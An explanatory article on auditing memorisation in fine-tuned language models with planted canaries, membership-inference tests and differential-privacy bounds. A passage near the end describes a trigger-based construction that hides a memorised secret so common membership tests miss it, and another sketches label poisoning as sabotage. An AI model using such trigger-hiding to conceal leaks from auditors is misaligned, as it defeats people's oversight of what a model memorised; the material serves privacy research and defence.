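# Measuring memorisation in fine-tuned language models with planted canaries and poisoned examples

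## Fine-tuning, memorisation and differential privacy: the basics

Fine-tuning means taking a language model that has been pretrained on a very large body of text and training it further on a smaller collection chosen for some task, such as a company's emails or a hospital's notes. The smaller collection is often private, and a fine-tuned model can memorise pieces of it and later reproduce them for anyone able to query it. To measure this, researchers plant canaries, which are artificial or deliberately altered examples, in the training data and test for them afterwards.

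Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, ran a simple version of the test at OpenAI. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen3 models to turn rough email drafts into polished ones, using about 16,500 pairs of draft and rewrite. They placed a few dozen invented emails among these. In one, a fictitious Noel Adler asks to move a workshop to Thursday. The draft ends with a blacked-out four-digit code, and the rewrite ends with the code itself, 2893, which nothing in the draft reveals. After training, the researchers gave the model the same draft, with the code still blacked out, and checked what it wrote in place of the code. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 times. When training included 64 such emails, each repeated 64 times, every model they tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, produced all 64 codes.

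One way to test whether the model has memorised the code is to let it write its most likely continuation and check whether the code is in it. Another is to compute the probability of each of the 10,000 possible codes and find the rank of the right one. The rank can reveal memorisation too weak to show in the output, and it is used to calculate exposure, a score in bits. Schwarzschild and colleagues report the two results separately, because a code can rank first among the candidates and still not appear when the model writes one token at a time.

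### Memorisation as a difference between two models

The code 2893 is convincing evidence because it is random. Ordinary text is harder to judge. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), who introduced canaries for language models in *The Secret Sharer*, point out that any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A high probability alone therefore doesn't prove memorisation. We also need to know how much of it is due to training on that particular example.

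Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a formula, adapting one that Feldman had proposed for classifiers:

mem(x) = average of M(model trained with x, x) − average of M(model trained without x, x)

Here M is any measure of performance on the example x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model predicts correctly. The averages are over random choices of the other training data and the randomness of training. To estimate them, the team trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. A news notice printed in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than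 models that weren't. An automatically written item about stock options scored 0.04, because models that hadn't trained on it had still seen near-copies about other companies.

Nobody retrains a large model hundreds of times to do this, and *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) gives the expense of retraining as the reason so many substitute measures exist. A canary is one of the better substitutes. Because the researcher invented it, the "trained without" side of the formula takes little extra work to estimate. For a random code, it is the probability of guessing the code by chance. For other canaries, the researcher can estimate it from held-out canaries, which are made in the same way but never trained on. Held-out canaries give the comparison as an average over a set of canaries, and only rarely for a single one.

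Using invented text also helps rule out pretraining as the source of what a model reproduces. Researchers often use the Enron emails, a public archive from the collapsed energy company, as a stand-in for private data, but the emails are also in the Pile, a dataset used to pretrain several open models. A model that reproduces a real Enron email after fine-tuning may therefore have learned it during pretraining. If the email was newly invented, the model can only have learned it from the fine-tuning data.

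### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting the model to output a training text, usually by prompting it with the start of that text. It is narrower than memorisation, because a model can memorise a passage and still assign it a probability too low for anyone to see it by sampling. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to 50-token passages from books in its training data with the probability it assigns to passages from a matched book outside that data. For some books, a probability barely above 10⁻²⁷ was too high to explain without memorisation.

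A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised. A capable chat model will repeat a paragraph from its prompt when asked, whether or not it trained on that paragraph. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 training texts and 3,000 unseen ones on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and the two success rates were equal. The example is deliberately silly, but serious cases need the same control, which is to run the identical procedure on comparable text that the model never trained on.

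Membership inference is easier than reconstructing a text, because the attacker already has the full text and only has to guess whether it was in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ran both attacks at Google on the same models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on Enron emails mixed with 3,000 canaries and held out another 3,000. For reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and compared the model's next ten tokens with the true ones. For membership inference, they scored each canary by its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the pretrained model. The subtraction corrects for how predictable the text already was before fine-tuning.

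Such a score is close to the counterfactual definition, with the pretrained model replacing the model trained without x. *TRAP* (2026) goes further and treats definitions of memorisation and attacks as one family of comparisons. A memorisation score with a threshold becomes a membership test, and the success of a membership test can measure memorisation for the whole model. In practice, then, the important difference between methods is what they compare the model's probability with.

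### Scoring a membership test

Most membership scores start from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a text of n tokens it is

loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

the average negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it. For a classifier it is the negative log-probability of the label on record. Low loss means that the model gave a high probability to what was actually there.

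Suppose five planted canaries have losses of 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3 after fine-tuning, and five held-out canaries have losses of 1.0, 1.8, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.9. The test labels a canary "trained on" if its loss falls below a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted canaries labelled "trained on", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of held-out canaries wrongly given that label.

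| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 5 = 40% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| 1.5 | 3 of 5 = 60% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 2.1 | 4 of 5 = 80% | 3 of 5 = 60% |

Loosening the threshold correctly identifies more planted canaries but also produces more false positives. The AUC (the area under the curve of TPR against FPR) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random planted canary has a lower loss than a random held-out one. Here, that is true for 20 of the 25 possible pairs (5 × 5), so the AUC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

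An average over all thresholds can hide the cases that matter most for privacy. An attacker who can name two people in a dataset with near certainty has done harm, even if the test is useless for everyone else. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, of 1% or 10%. Ten canaries are far too few to measure this, because with five held-out canaries the FPR can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

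### What a canary looks like

The oldest form of canary is a random secret in a fixed sentence. Carlini and colleagues used "The random number is 281265017", with nine digits drawn at random, and Noel Adler's code derives from this form. Mitchell and colleagues tried a more lifelike template, a short self-introduction whose name, age, address, job and phone number come from a random generator. All of these canaries have a known list of alternatives to the planted secret, so the secret can be ranked against them.

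Other canaries are unusual texts with no separate secret inside them. A text unlike anything else in the data tends to influence training more, which makes it easier to detect. At the extreme, Mitchell and colleagues drew 60 tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 260,000. In their own, milder proposal, they ask a language model for a plausible Enron email but sample its words at a high "temperature", which makes unlikely words more frequent, so the result still resembles an email but reads oddly. The tester then checks whether the text can be identified as training data, or whether its ending can be reconstructed.

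A third kind keeps a real text and changes its label. Ma, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2024), in *Efficient and Private*, fine-tuned small classifiers, mostly DistilBERT, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They flipped the labels of 30 training examples and 30 test examples. A classifier that has only learned the task should label an enthusiastic review positive. If it gives "negative" a high probability for the flipped training reviews but not for the flipped test reviews, it has memorised the flipped training labels. The comparison is necessary because some reviews are sarcastic or mixed, and the model would have got them wrong anyway. With two possible labels, the secret is a single bit, so one flipped review provides very little evidence and memorisation has to be measured across the group.

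A mislabelled training example is a poisoned example, a term that usually means sabotage in computer security. An attacker who wanted a classifier to favour one film would mislabel many reviews in a consistent pattern and judge success by how the model treats new reviews. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, flip only a few labels, so that accuracy on everything else hardly changes, and take their measurements only on the flipped examples. How much canaries harm a model depends on how many are planted. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of the training emails in their main experiments to get clear statistics, and found that repeating their strangest canaries many times made the model worse at predicting ordinary emails.

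### What each fine-tuning method trains

Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) keeps most or all of the original weights fixed and trains a small set of parameters, which saves memory and may also limit what the model can memorise. The counts below come from *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) and are for Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The paper gives no figures for adapters or (IA)³.

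| Method | What it trains | Parameters trained (1B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 1 billion |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors that each attention layer treats as if they stood before the text | 130 million |
| Head fine-tuning | The last layer only, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token | 100 million |
| LoRA | A low-rank change to chosen weight matrices | 1 million |
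| Adapters | Small new layers inside the feedforward blocks | – |
| (IA)³ | Vectors that scale selected internal activations up or down | – |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces a weight matrix W of size d × k with

W′ = W + AB,

where A has size d × r, B has size r × k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, W has about 4.2 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 32,768, which is 128 times fewer. The rank sets how much the change can express, and so serves as a dial for capacity.

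An adapter compresses the activations through a narrow "bottleneck", expands them again and passes the result on. With a bottleneck of 32, Ma and colleagues' adapters have about 600,000 parameters, compared with 67 million for all of DistilBERT.

Reported counts of trainable parameters can include more than the prefix or the low-rank matrices. Prefix tuning is meant to be lightweight, but here it trains more parameters than tuning the head does. Marek and colleagues use a prefix of 64 positions, which would need only about 4 million parameters in Pythia 1B, so the figure of 130 million probably includes an auxiliary network that generates the prefix during training. Ma and colleagues list 739,586 trainable parameters for LoRA at rank 8, but the low-rank matrices account for only 147,456 of these. The remainder exactly matches the size of DistilBERT's classification layers, which were evidently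 trained too and so could help memorise a flipped label.

### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Canaries measure what a model did memorise. Differential privacy (DP) limits in advance what it can memorise. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

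The outcome is the trained model, so the bound also covers anything anyone later does with the model, including canary tests. The privacy budget ε allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^ε, which is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, so the formal guarantee is very weak at the larger budgets. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, which Ma and colleagues set to 10⁻⁵. "Differ in one record" can mean that one dataset has an extra record or that one record replaces another. Since a replacement is a removal plus an addition, budgets under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

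Differential privacy (DP) and counterfactual memorisation both compare training with an example to training without it. Zhang and colleagues' measure of counterfactual memorisation averages over typical datasets for a given example, while DP bounds the worst case over all datasets and examples. A model can therefore memorise much less than its privacy budget permits.

The usual way to train with such a guarantee is DP-SGD, a modification of gradient descent. A gradient is the list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the loss. One step goes as follows.

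1. Draw a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability.
2. Compute the gradient of each example g separately. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and hand the result to the usual optimiser.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

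g̃ = Σ g / max(1, ‖g‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I).

If C = 1.5, the value that Ma and colleagues used, and a typical review has a gradient of length 1, clipping leaves that gradient unchanged. A mislabelled review might have a gradient of length 12, because the model gives its label a low probability, and clipping would shrink it to 1.5, an eighth of its original length. Clipping therefore has the most effect on the kind of example that canaries imitate. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, which comes from adding noise that is large enough relative to C to obscure whether any one example was used in training. An accounting procedure then combines all the training steps into a single ε and δ.

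DP-SGD applies to whichever parameters the fine-tuning method trains, provided the software can compute a separate gradient for each example. Ma and colleagues had to leave (IA)³ out of their private runs because their library could not do this. At equal ε and δ, LoRA and full fine-tuning carry the same guarantee, so if canaries show that one memorises more than the other, the guarantee alone cannot explain the difference. Private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give this gap as their reason for pretraining a Google model with DP from the start.

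### The unit of privacy

Differential privacy is defined in terms of datasets that differ in one record, so what it protects depends on what counts as a record. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, a record is one labelled example, such as a film review. Marek and colleagues join all the texts of a dataset end to end and cut the result into chunks of 256 tokens, and their guarantee covers one chunk. A long email may therefore span several chunks, each protected separately, and two short emails by different people may share one chunk.

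The choice of privacy unit often follows from engineering. DP-SGD clips one gradient per training sequence, so the way a pipeline packs text into sequences largely determines what the guarantee protects, as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *How to DP-fy Your Data*. VaultGemma has a budget of ε ≤ 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A document that appeared seven times therefore has weaker protection than the stated budget suggests, as does a canary planted more than once.

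The alternative is to protect everything that one person contributed. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) calls this user-level privacy, as opposed to item-level privacy, which protects a single interaction. It argues that user-level privacy is the natural goal for sequential data, because patterns can run through a whole conversation even when each message in it is safe. User-level privacy requires knowing who wrote each text. One simple way to provide it is to keep only one text per person, but this discards data.

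Even user-level privacy does not protect every secret. If ten colleagues mention the office door code in their emails, removing any one person's emails leaves nine others who mention it. A model can therefore learn the code and still satisfy user-level privacy, which limits only how much any one person's data can affect the model.

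## What a privacy guarantee allows a canary to reveal

A privacy budget limits how well any canary test can perform, and the limit follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Let S be the set of trained models for which a membership test labels a given canary "trained on". The TPR is then the probability that training with the canary produces a model in S, and the FPR is the probability that training without the canary does. The definition compares exactly these two probabilities, so

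TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

a form of the limit that appears in *That which we call private* (2019). The definition also holds for the models outside S, and with the two datasets swapped. This gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

A test that rarely flags an unseen canary must therefore miss some planted ones. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that differential privacy is equivalent to the two inequalities holding for every test and every pair of neighbouring datasets. No attack can violate these inequalities, however much the attacker knows, and the guarantee imposes no further restriction.

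At an FPR of 1%, the first inequality caps the TPR at about 2.7% for ε = 1 and 55% for ε = 4. For ε = 8 it gives 2,981%, which is no limit, so the second inequality sets the cap at 99.97%.

The cap on the AUC comes from drawing the best curve that both inequalities permit. With δ near 0, the curve rises from the origin with slope e^ε until the FPR reaches a = 1/(e^ε + 1) and the TPR reaches 1 − a. From there a flatter line runs to the top right corner. The area under the two pieces is

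a(1 − a)/2 + (1 − a)(2 − a)/2 = 1 − a = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

When a coin flip decides whether the canary goes into the training data, an attacker's best possible accuracy at guessing the result is e^ε/(e^ε + 1). *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves this and gives a private procedure against which an attacker reaches that accuracy. The gap between TPR and FPR is largest at the bend in the curve, where it is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or tanh(ε/2). *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that a nonzero δ adds 2δ to the numerator, which is negligible at δ = 10⁻⁵.

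| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUC | Largest TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 0.999 |

A privacy guarantee of ε = 8 still allows an attack to identify nearly every planted canary with hardly any false positives. If a canary test on such a model gives an AUC of 0.55, that is an empirical finding about that model, data and attack, and it could not have been predicted from the stated privacy budget.

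At ε = 0.1 the guarantee forces every test close to guessing, yet Marek and colleagues report AUCs as high as 0.80 at this budget. The caps apply to probabilities over repeated training runs, which a tester with one model can only estimate, so a small excess may be chance. A large excess suggests that the members and non-members differed in some way besides membership, or that the private training did not deliver its stated budget. The same inequalities also give a minimum ε from a measured TPR and FPR. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) obtained a lower bound on ε of about 1 for a model trained at ε = 4.

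### Why attacks fall short of the cap

Part of the gap between the cap and the measurement comes from summarising the guarantee as a single (ε, δ) pair. DP-SGD satisfies a different δ for every ε, and together these pairs restrict an attacker more than any one of them does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image classification. At an FPR of 10%, the pair reported at δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow a TPR of 99.95%, which implies an ε of roughly 7.5. The full set of pairs limits the TPR to 61%.

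They propose reporting a single number μ instead. It describes the curve

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the best an attacker could do at telling apart two bell curves whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. The curve fits DP-SGD almost perfectly in their tests. A cap of 61% at 10% FPR corresponds to μ ≈ 1.56, which puts the cap on the AUC at about 0.87 and the cap on the TPR at 1% FPR at about 22%. So the noise settings of a run can rule out a good deal that its ε does not. They still leave plenty of room above an AUC of 0.55.

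Budgets are also hard to compare when δ differs. Gomez and colleagues show that a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The rest of the gap has to do with what the attacker knows. Differential privacy covers the worst case, including an attacker who knows every record except the one being tested. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the guarantee at ε ≥ 7 "essentially vacuous" and ask why real attacks still fail there. Their attacker knows a pool of 2n records but not which random half went into training, much like a tester who plants half of a set of canaries and holds out the rest.

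For the exponential mechanism, a standard private procedure, the attacker's uncertainty shrinks the effective privacy budget 75-fold for some groups of records. A formal ε of 7.5 then protects as well as 0.1 would, and the attacker is right at most 52.5% of the time. The reduction was smaller when the simulated data were more spread out, because outliers are easier to detect. Canaries are outliers by design, so they should benefit less than ordinary text. The factor of 75 does not carry over to fine-tuning a language model, because the analysis covers only simple mechanisms. But it shows that an attacker's ignorance can account for a very large gap between the formal guarantee and the effective protection.

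### Repeated canaries

A canary planted k times amounts to k records, and removing all of them takes k steps. Each step can multiply the probability by e^ε and add δ, so the k copies together have a budget of kε and

δₖ = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cap on the TPR at 1% FPR is 2.7% for a single copy of a canary. Four copies have a combined ε of 4, which raises the cap to 55%. Eight copies have a combined ε of 8 and a δ of about 0.017, and the cap is close to 100%. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated each email 64 times, so if they had trained with ε = 0.1, the combined ε for each email's copies would have been 6.4.

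The privacy guarantee is weaker for a repeated canary, so a tester who wants to check the stated ε has to plant each canary once, or plant it k times and compare the result with the guarantee for k copies.

A common textbook rule for calculating this weaker guarantee sets the combined δ at k·e^(kε)·δ, which is 0.24 for the eight copies above. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, points out that this rule ignores DP-SGD's random sampling, which puts only a few of the copies in each batch. He computes the exact guarantee by tracking the distribution of the number of copies per batch. The rule can also fail numerically. A widely used library that relied on it reported an infinite ε for nine or more copies in a run of 2,000 steps. If δ has to stay fixed, k times the single-record ε is only a lower limit on the group's privacy budget.

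### The same cap on memorisation

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, extend the limit from membership tests to counterfactual memorisation, the difference in a score between models trained with and without an example. Suppose the score lies between 0 and 1, like the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Anyone can turn it into a membership test by answering "trained on" with a probability equal to the score. The average score with the example is then the TPR, and the average without it is the FPR. Memorisation therefore cannot exceed the largest gap between the two:

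mem(x) ≤ tanh(ε/2).

The capitalised news notice in Zhang and colleagues' experiments scored 0.65, which would have been impossible under a privacy budget ε below about 1.55. This cap applies only to bounded scores. Loss has no upper limit, so no value of ε alone can cap a difference in loss.

For k copies, replacing ε with kε gives a valid cap of tanh(kε/2), but no procedure with budget ε can reach it when k is 2 or more. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that applying the single-record cap k times in succession gives the exact limit. For two copies at ε = 1 and an FPR of 11.9%, doubling the budget would allow a TPR of 88.1%, whereas applying the single-record cap twice raises 11.9% to 32.4% and then to 75.1%. The largest possible memorisation is therefore 0.632, compared with tanh(1) = 0.762. Che and colleagues checked this by releasing noisy counts of a repeated canary, and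 measured 0.631.

They then looked at real fine-tuning. They trained Pythia-410m on encyclopedia text at seven budgets from ε = 0.05 to ε = 16. They planted canaries once, twice, four times or eight times, with 32 canaries for each of the 28 combinations. Memorisation was at most 0.006 in every one, and they extracted no canary. Without clipping or noise, memorisation rose with repetition:

| Copies | Memorisation without DP | Highest value at any ε from 0.05 to 16 |
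|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | ≤ 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.035 | ≤ 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.178 | ≤ 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.552 | ≤ 0.006 |

Che and colleagues warn against reading this as confirmation of the theory, because at common budgets the cap is so high that "measuring zero against it tests nothing". For one copy, the cap is 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.96 from ε = 4 upward. Only eight of the 28 combinations, all with ε ≤ 0.25, had both a low enough cap (at most 0.2) and precise enough measurements for a violation to show. In the strictest of these, the cap was 0.025 and the measured value was −0.006, with a standard error of 0.003.

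The results are more informative as evidence about DP-SGD in practice. The single-copy canaries provide little evidence, since the model hardly memorised them even without protection. With eight copies, private training reduced memorisation from 0.552 to almost nothing, even at ε = 16. At that setting the combined budget is 128 and the formal cap is 1, so the guarantee cannot explain the reduction. The unprotected run dropped both clipping and noise, so the experiment does not show which of them prevented the memorisation.

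### Secrets that are easy to guess

A similar inequality bounds extraction, with the chance of guessing the secret in place of the FPR. Let κ be the probability that someone who never saw the trained model would include the secret in a list of m guesses. Che and colleagues prove that an attacker with access to the model and m guesses succeeds with probability at most e^ε·κ + δ. When the second inequality gives a tighter bound, it applies instead, as before.

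The canaries introduced earlier differ enormously in κ. For a single guess, and ignoring δ, the caps are as follows.

| Secret | Chance of guessing | Cap at ε = 1 | Cap at ε = 4 | Cap at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random binary label | 1 in 2 | 82% | 99% | 99.98% |
| Four-digit code | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | < 0.001% | < 0.001% | < 0.001% |

Recovering many four-digit codes, each planted once, from a model with a claimed ε of 4 would be evidence against the claim. If the claimed ε were 8, recovering a quarter of the codes would be consistent with it. Recovering nine-digit numbers would be evidence against either claim.

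Che and colleagues express the requirement as a floor on entropy. To keep the success rate below τ, the secret needs at least

ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ)

bits of min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest secret. For ε = 4, one guess and τ = 10%, the floor is 9.09 bits, and a four-digit code has 13.3. Repetition raises the floor, because kε replaces ε. Four copies at ε = 4 would require 26.4 bits, about twice what the code has.

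The floor matters most for natural-looking canaries, because a language model may guess their endings without having seen them. Che and colleagues sampled secrets from the base model and tested them on Pythia-410m fine-tuned at ε = 4. Guessing alone reproduced none of the 39 canaries above the floor but 32.1% of those below it, which a careless tester could have counted as leakage. The fine-tuned model leaked none of either kind.

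The floor depends on the likeliest ending, so measuring how surprising the chosen secret is does not solve the problem. A rare ending may have been drawn from a distribution in which another ending is very likely. In one of the two sweeps, 140 of 240 canaries looked safe when measured by the surprise of the chosen secret but fell below the floor when measured by the likeliest ending. A membership test avoids this problem because its held-out canaries are as guessable as the planted ones.

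### Memorised without being extractable, and the reverse

Che and colleagues built counterexamples showing that a canary with a high memorisation score may not be at risk of extraction, and that one with no score may still be extractable.

For the first, they trained Pythia-410m on data in which a four-token secret was hidden among decoys. At each position the true token was one of four equally likely options, giving 256 possible paths. The model gave the true tokens much higher probability than a model without that training would, and a loss-based test perfectly distinguished the secrets from unseen text. But the training did not make the true path more likely than the other 255. The model's most likely continuation did not reveal the secret, and a list of 16 candidates contained it in one trial out of 16, the rate expected by chance.

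The second construction uses a trigger, a special phrase unrelated to the document that contains the secret. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on the trigger followed by the secret, leaving out the document itself. Prompting with the trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time, while prompting with the document's opening almost never did. The best of the commonly used membership tests detected only 8% to 23% of secrets that were one or two tokens long, at an FPR of 5%. It detected at least 94% of 16-token secrets, because at that length the model had learned the secret's token sequence regardless of what came before it. LiRA, a more compute-intensive attack that trains comparison models for each example, detected the secrets at every length.

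This second case arises only if someone who controls the training run wants to hide the leak. When the researchers also trained the model on the document itself, the ordinary scores detected the secret immediately. The first case is more relevant to a tester who plants canaries in good faith. A low loss on a canary is good evidence that the model trained on it, but weaker evidence that an outsider could extract it.

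### Data outside the guarantee

None of these caps limits what a model memorised in pretraining, because that material is present whether or not a record was in the fine-tuning data. Before any fine-tuning, a pretrained model satisfies ε = 0 for a company's private messages, but it may still reproduce personal details from the web.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argue that it is misleading to advertise a model as privacy-preserving when the guarantee covers only its fine-tuning data. In their example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee held, because the number came from a document that was online years earlier. The company is imaginary, but Peter W. is a real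 person whose number GPT-2 has memorised.

One could argue that the harm occurred when the number went online, or that the public only needs a better explanation of what the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a model can spread such details far beyond the context in which someone posted them, and that people already find differential privacy hard to understand without having to distinguish two classes of data. Whoever is right about the label, a newly invented canary in the fine-tuning data cannot detect this kind of leak. The company could plant thousands of canaries, find no trace of them, and still have a model that gives out Peter W.'s number.

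## Controls and sample sizes for a canary test

A canary test is a randomised experiment in which the treatment is inclusion in the training data. The planted canaries are the treated group and the held-out canaries are the control group. If the groups differ in any other way, that difference, rather than memorisation, may explain a gap between their scores. The Enron tests by Mitchell and colleagues are a good recent example of this design.

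1. Generate one pool of canaries. They made 6,000 of each type they wanted to compare.
2. Assign each canary at random to be planted or held out. They split each pool in half.
3. Fix the number of copies. They planted each canary 1, 3, 10 or 30 times in separate runs, replacing real emails so that the training set stayed the same size.
4. Train, with the canaries scattered through the data. They recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the model for release, so that the result applies to that model.
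5. Score both groups in the same way. They used the same formula for every canary and only its first 60 tokens, so length could not matter.
6. Report the uncertainty. They recalculated the result on many random resamples of the scores (a bootstrap) to get a 95% interval.

### One pool for both groups

The best evidence for random assignment comes from research on pretrained models. Outside researchers cannot choose what goes into these models' training data, so they have to collect "members" (texts that were in it) and "non-members" afterwards, usually by date.

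Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, showed how much the choice of non-members can distort a result. They tested Pythia 12B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. When the non-members were unseen articles from the same collection, an attack based on loss had an AUC of 0.516, and one that also subtracts another model's loss had an AUC of 0.579. They then replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, over three years after the newest training article, and the AUCs rose to 0.680 and 0.796. The model was the same in both tests, so the increase did not come from more memorisation. The newer articles were probably harder to predict because they contained new terms and ideas.

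Earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 using non-members chosen by date. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce those datasets, so they left open whether dates explained the whole difference. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members in several such datasets using only word counts, without a language model. On WikiMIA, a popular dataset that compares Wikipedia texts from before 2017 with texts from after 2023, the classifier had an AUC of 0.99, mostly because of the years mentioned in the texts.

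*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports the same problem in eight published datasets. On each one, a method that ignored the model beat the best reported attack that used it. On WikiMIA, a method based on word counts identified 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best attack identified 43.2%. The models may still have memorised some of these texts, but these datasets cannot be used to test whether they did.

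Such differences are hard to remove afterwards. Das and colleagues examined a dataset comparing scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even there, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month. Meeus and colleagues examined old books matched by year of publication and found that the groups still differed because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its files.

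Filtering the data can also create a difference between members and non-members. Unseen texts often share phrases with the training data, which makes membership hard to define. When Duan and colleagues dropped the unseen Wikipedia texts with the most overlap, the AUC of the loss attack rose from 0.516 to 0.666, because the remaining non-members were unusual. Testers should therefore apply every filter to the canaries before randomly splitting them. If they discard held-out canaries that resemble real emails but keep planted ones that do, the control group is no longer fair.

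Careful matching can help when random assignment is impossible. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members of OLMo 2's training data on word frequencies and, where they could, on quality and date. A word-count classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42. The 0.68 may still be slightly too high, because they also filtered the non-members for overlap, and a word-count classifier might not detect the effect of that filtering.

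Researchers who plant their own canaries can avoid these problems and easily check that they have. Meeus and colleagues ran their word-count classifier on 500 planted and 500 held-out canaries from CroissantLLM, a model whose developers had let researchers add synthetic texts to the pretraining data. The AUC was 0.543 with a standard deviation of 0.037, which is compatible with guessing. In fine-tuning, researchers can also score both groups with the pretrained model. The AUC should be close to 0.5 because that model has not yet trained on any canary.

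### How many canaries

Random assignment makes the groups equal on average, but small groups can still differ by luck. The size of this error is easy to calculate for the AUC. If the model memorised nothing, the scores of m planted and n held-out canaries come from the same distribution, so every way of interleaving them in a ranking is equally likely. Over all those rankings, the AUC averages 0.5 with a standard error of

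√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

| Planted | Held out | Standard error | AUCs to expect by chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.191 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The worked example, with five planted and five held-out canaries, had an AUC of 0.80. A model that had memorised nothing would reach 0.80 or more by chance about one time in 13. With 30 of each, the numbers in Ma and colleagues' study of flipped reviews, an AUC of 0.62 would be unremarkable for such a model.

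Held-out canaries are easy to add, because they take up no training data and cannot harm the model. But adding more helps only up to a point. With 30 planted canaries, the standard error never falls below 0.053, however many the tester holds out.

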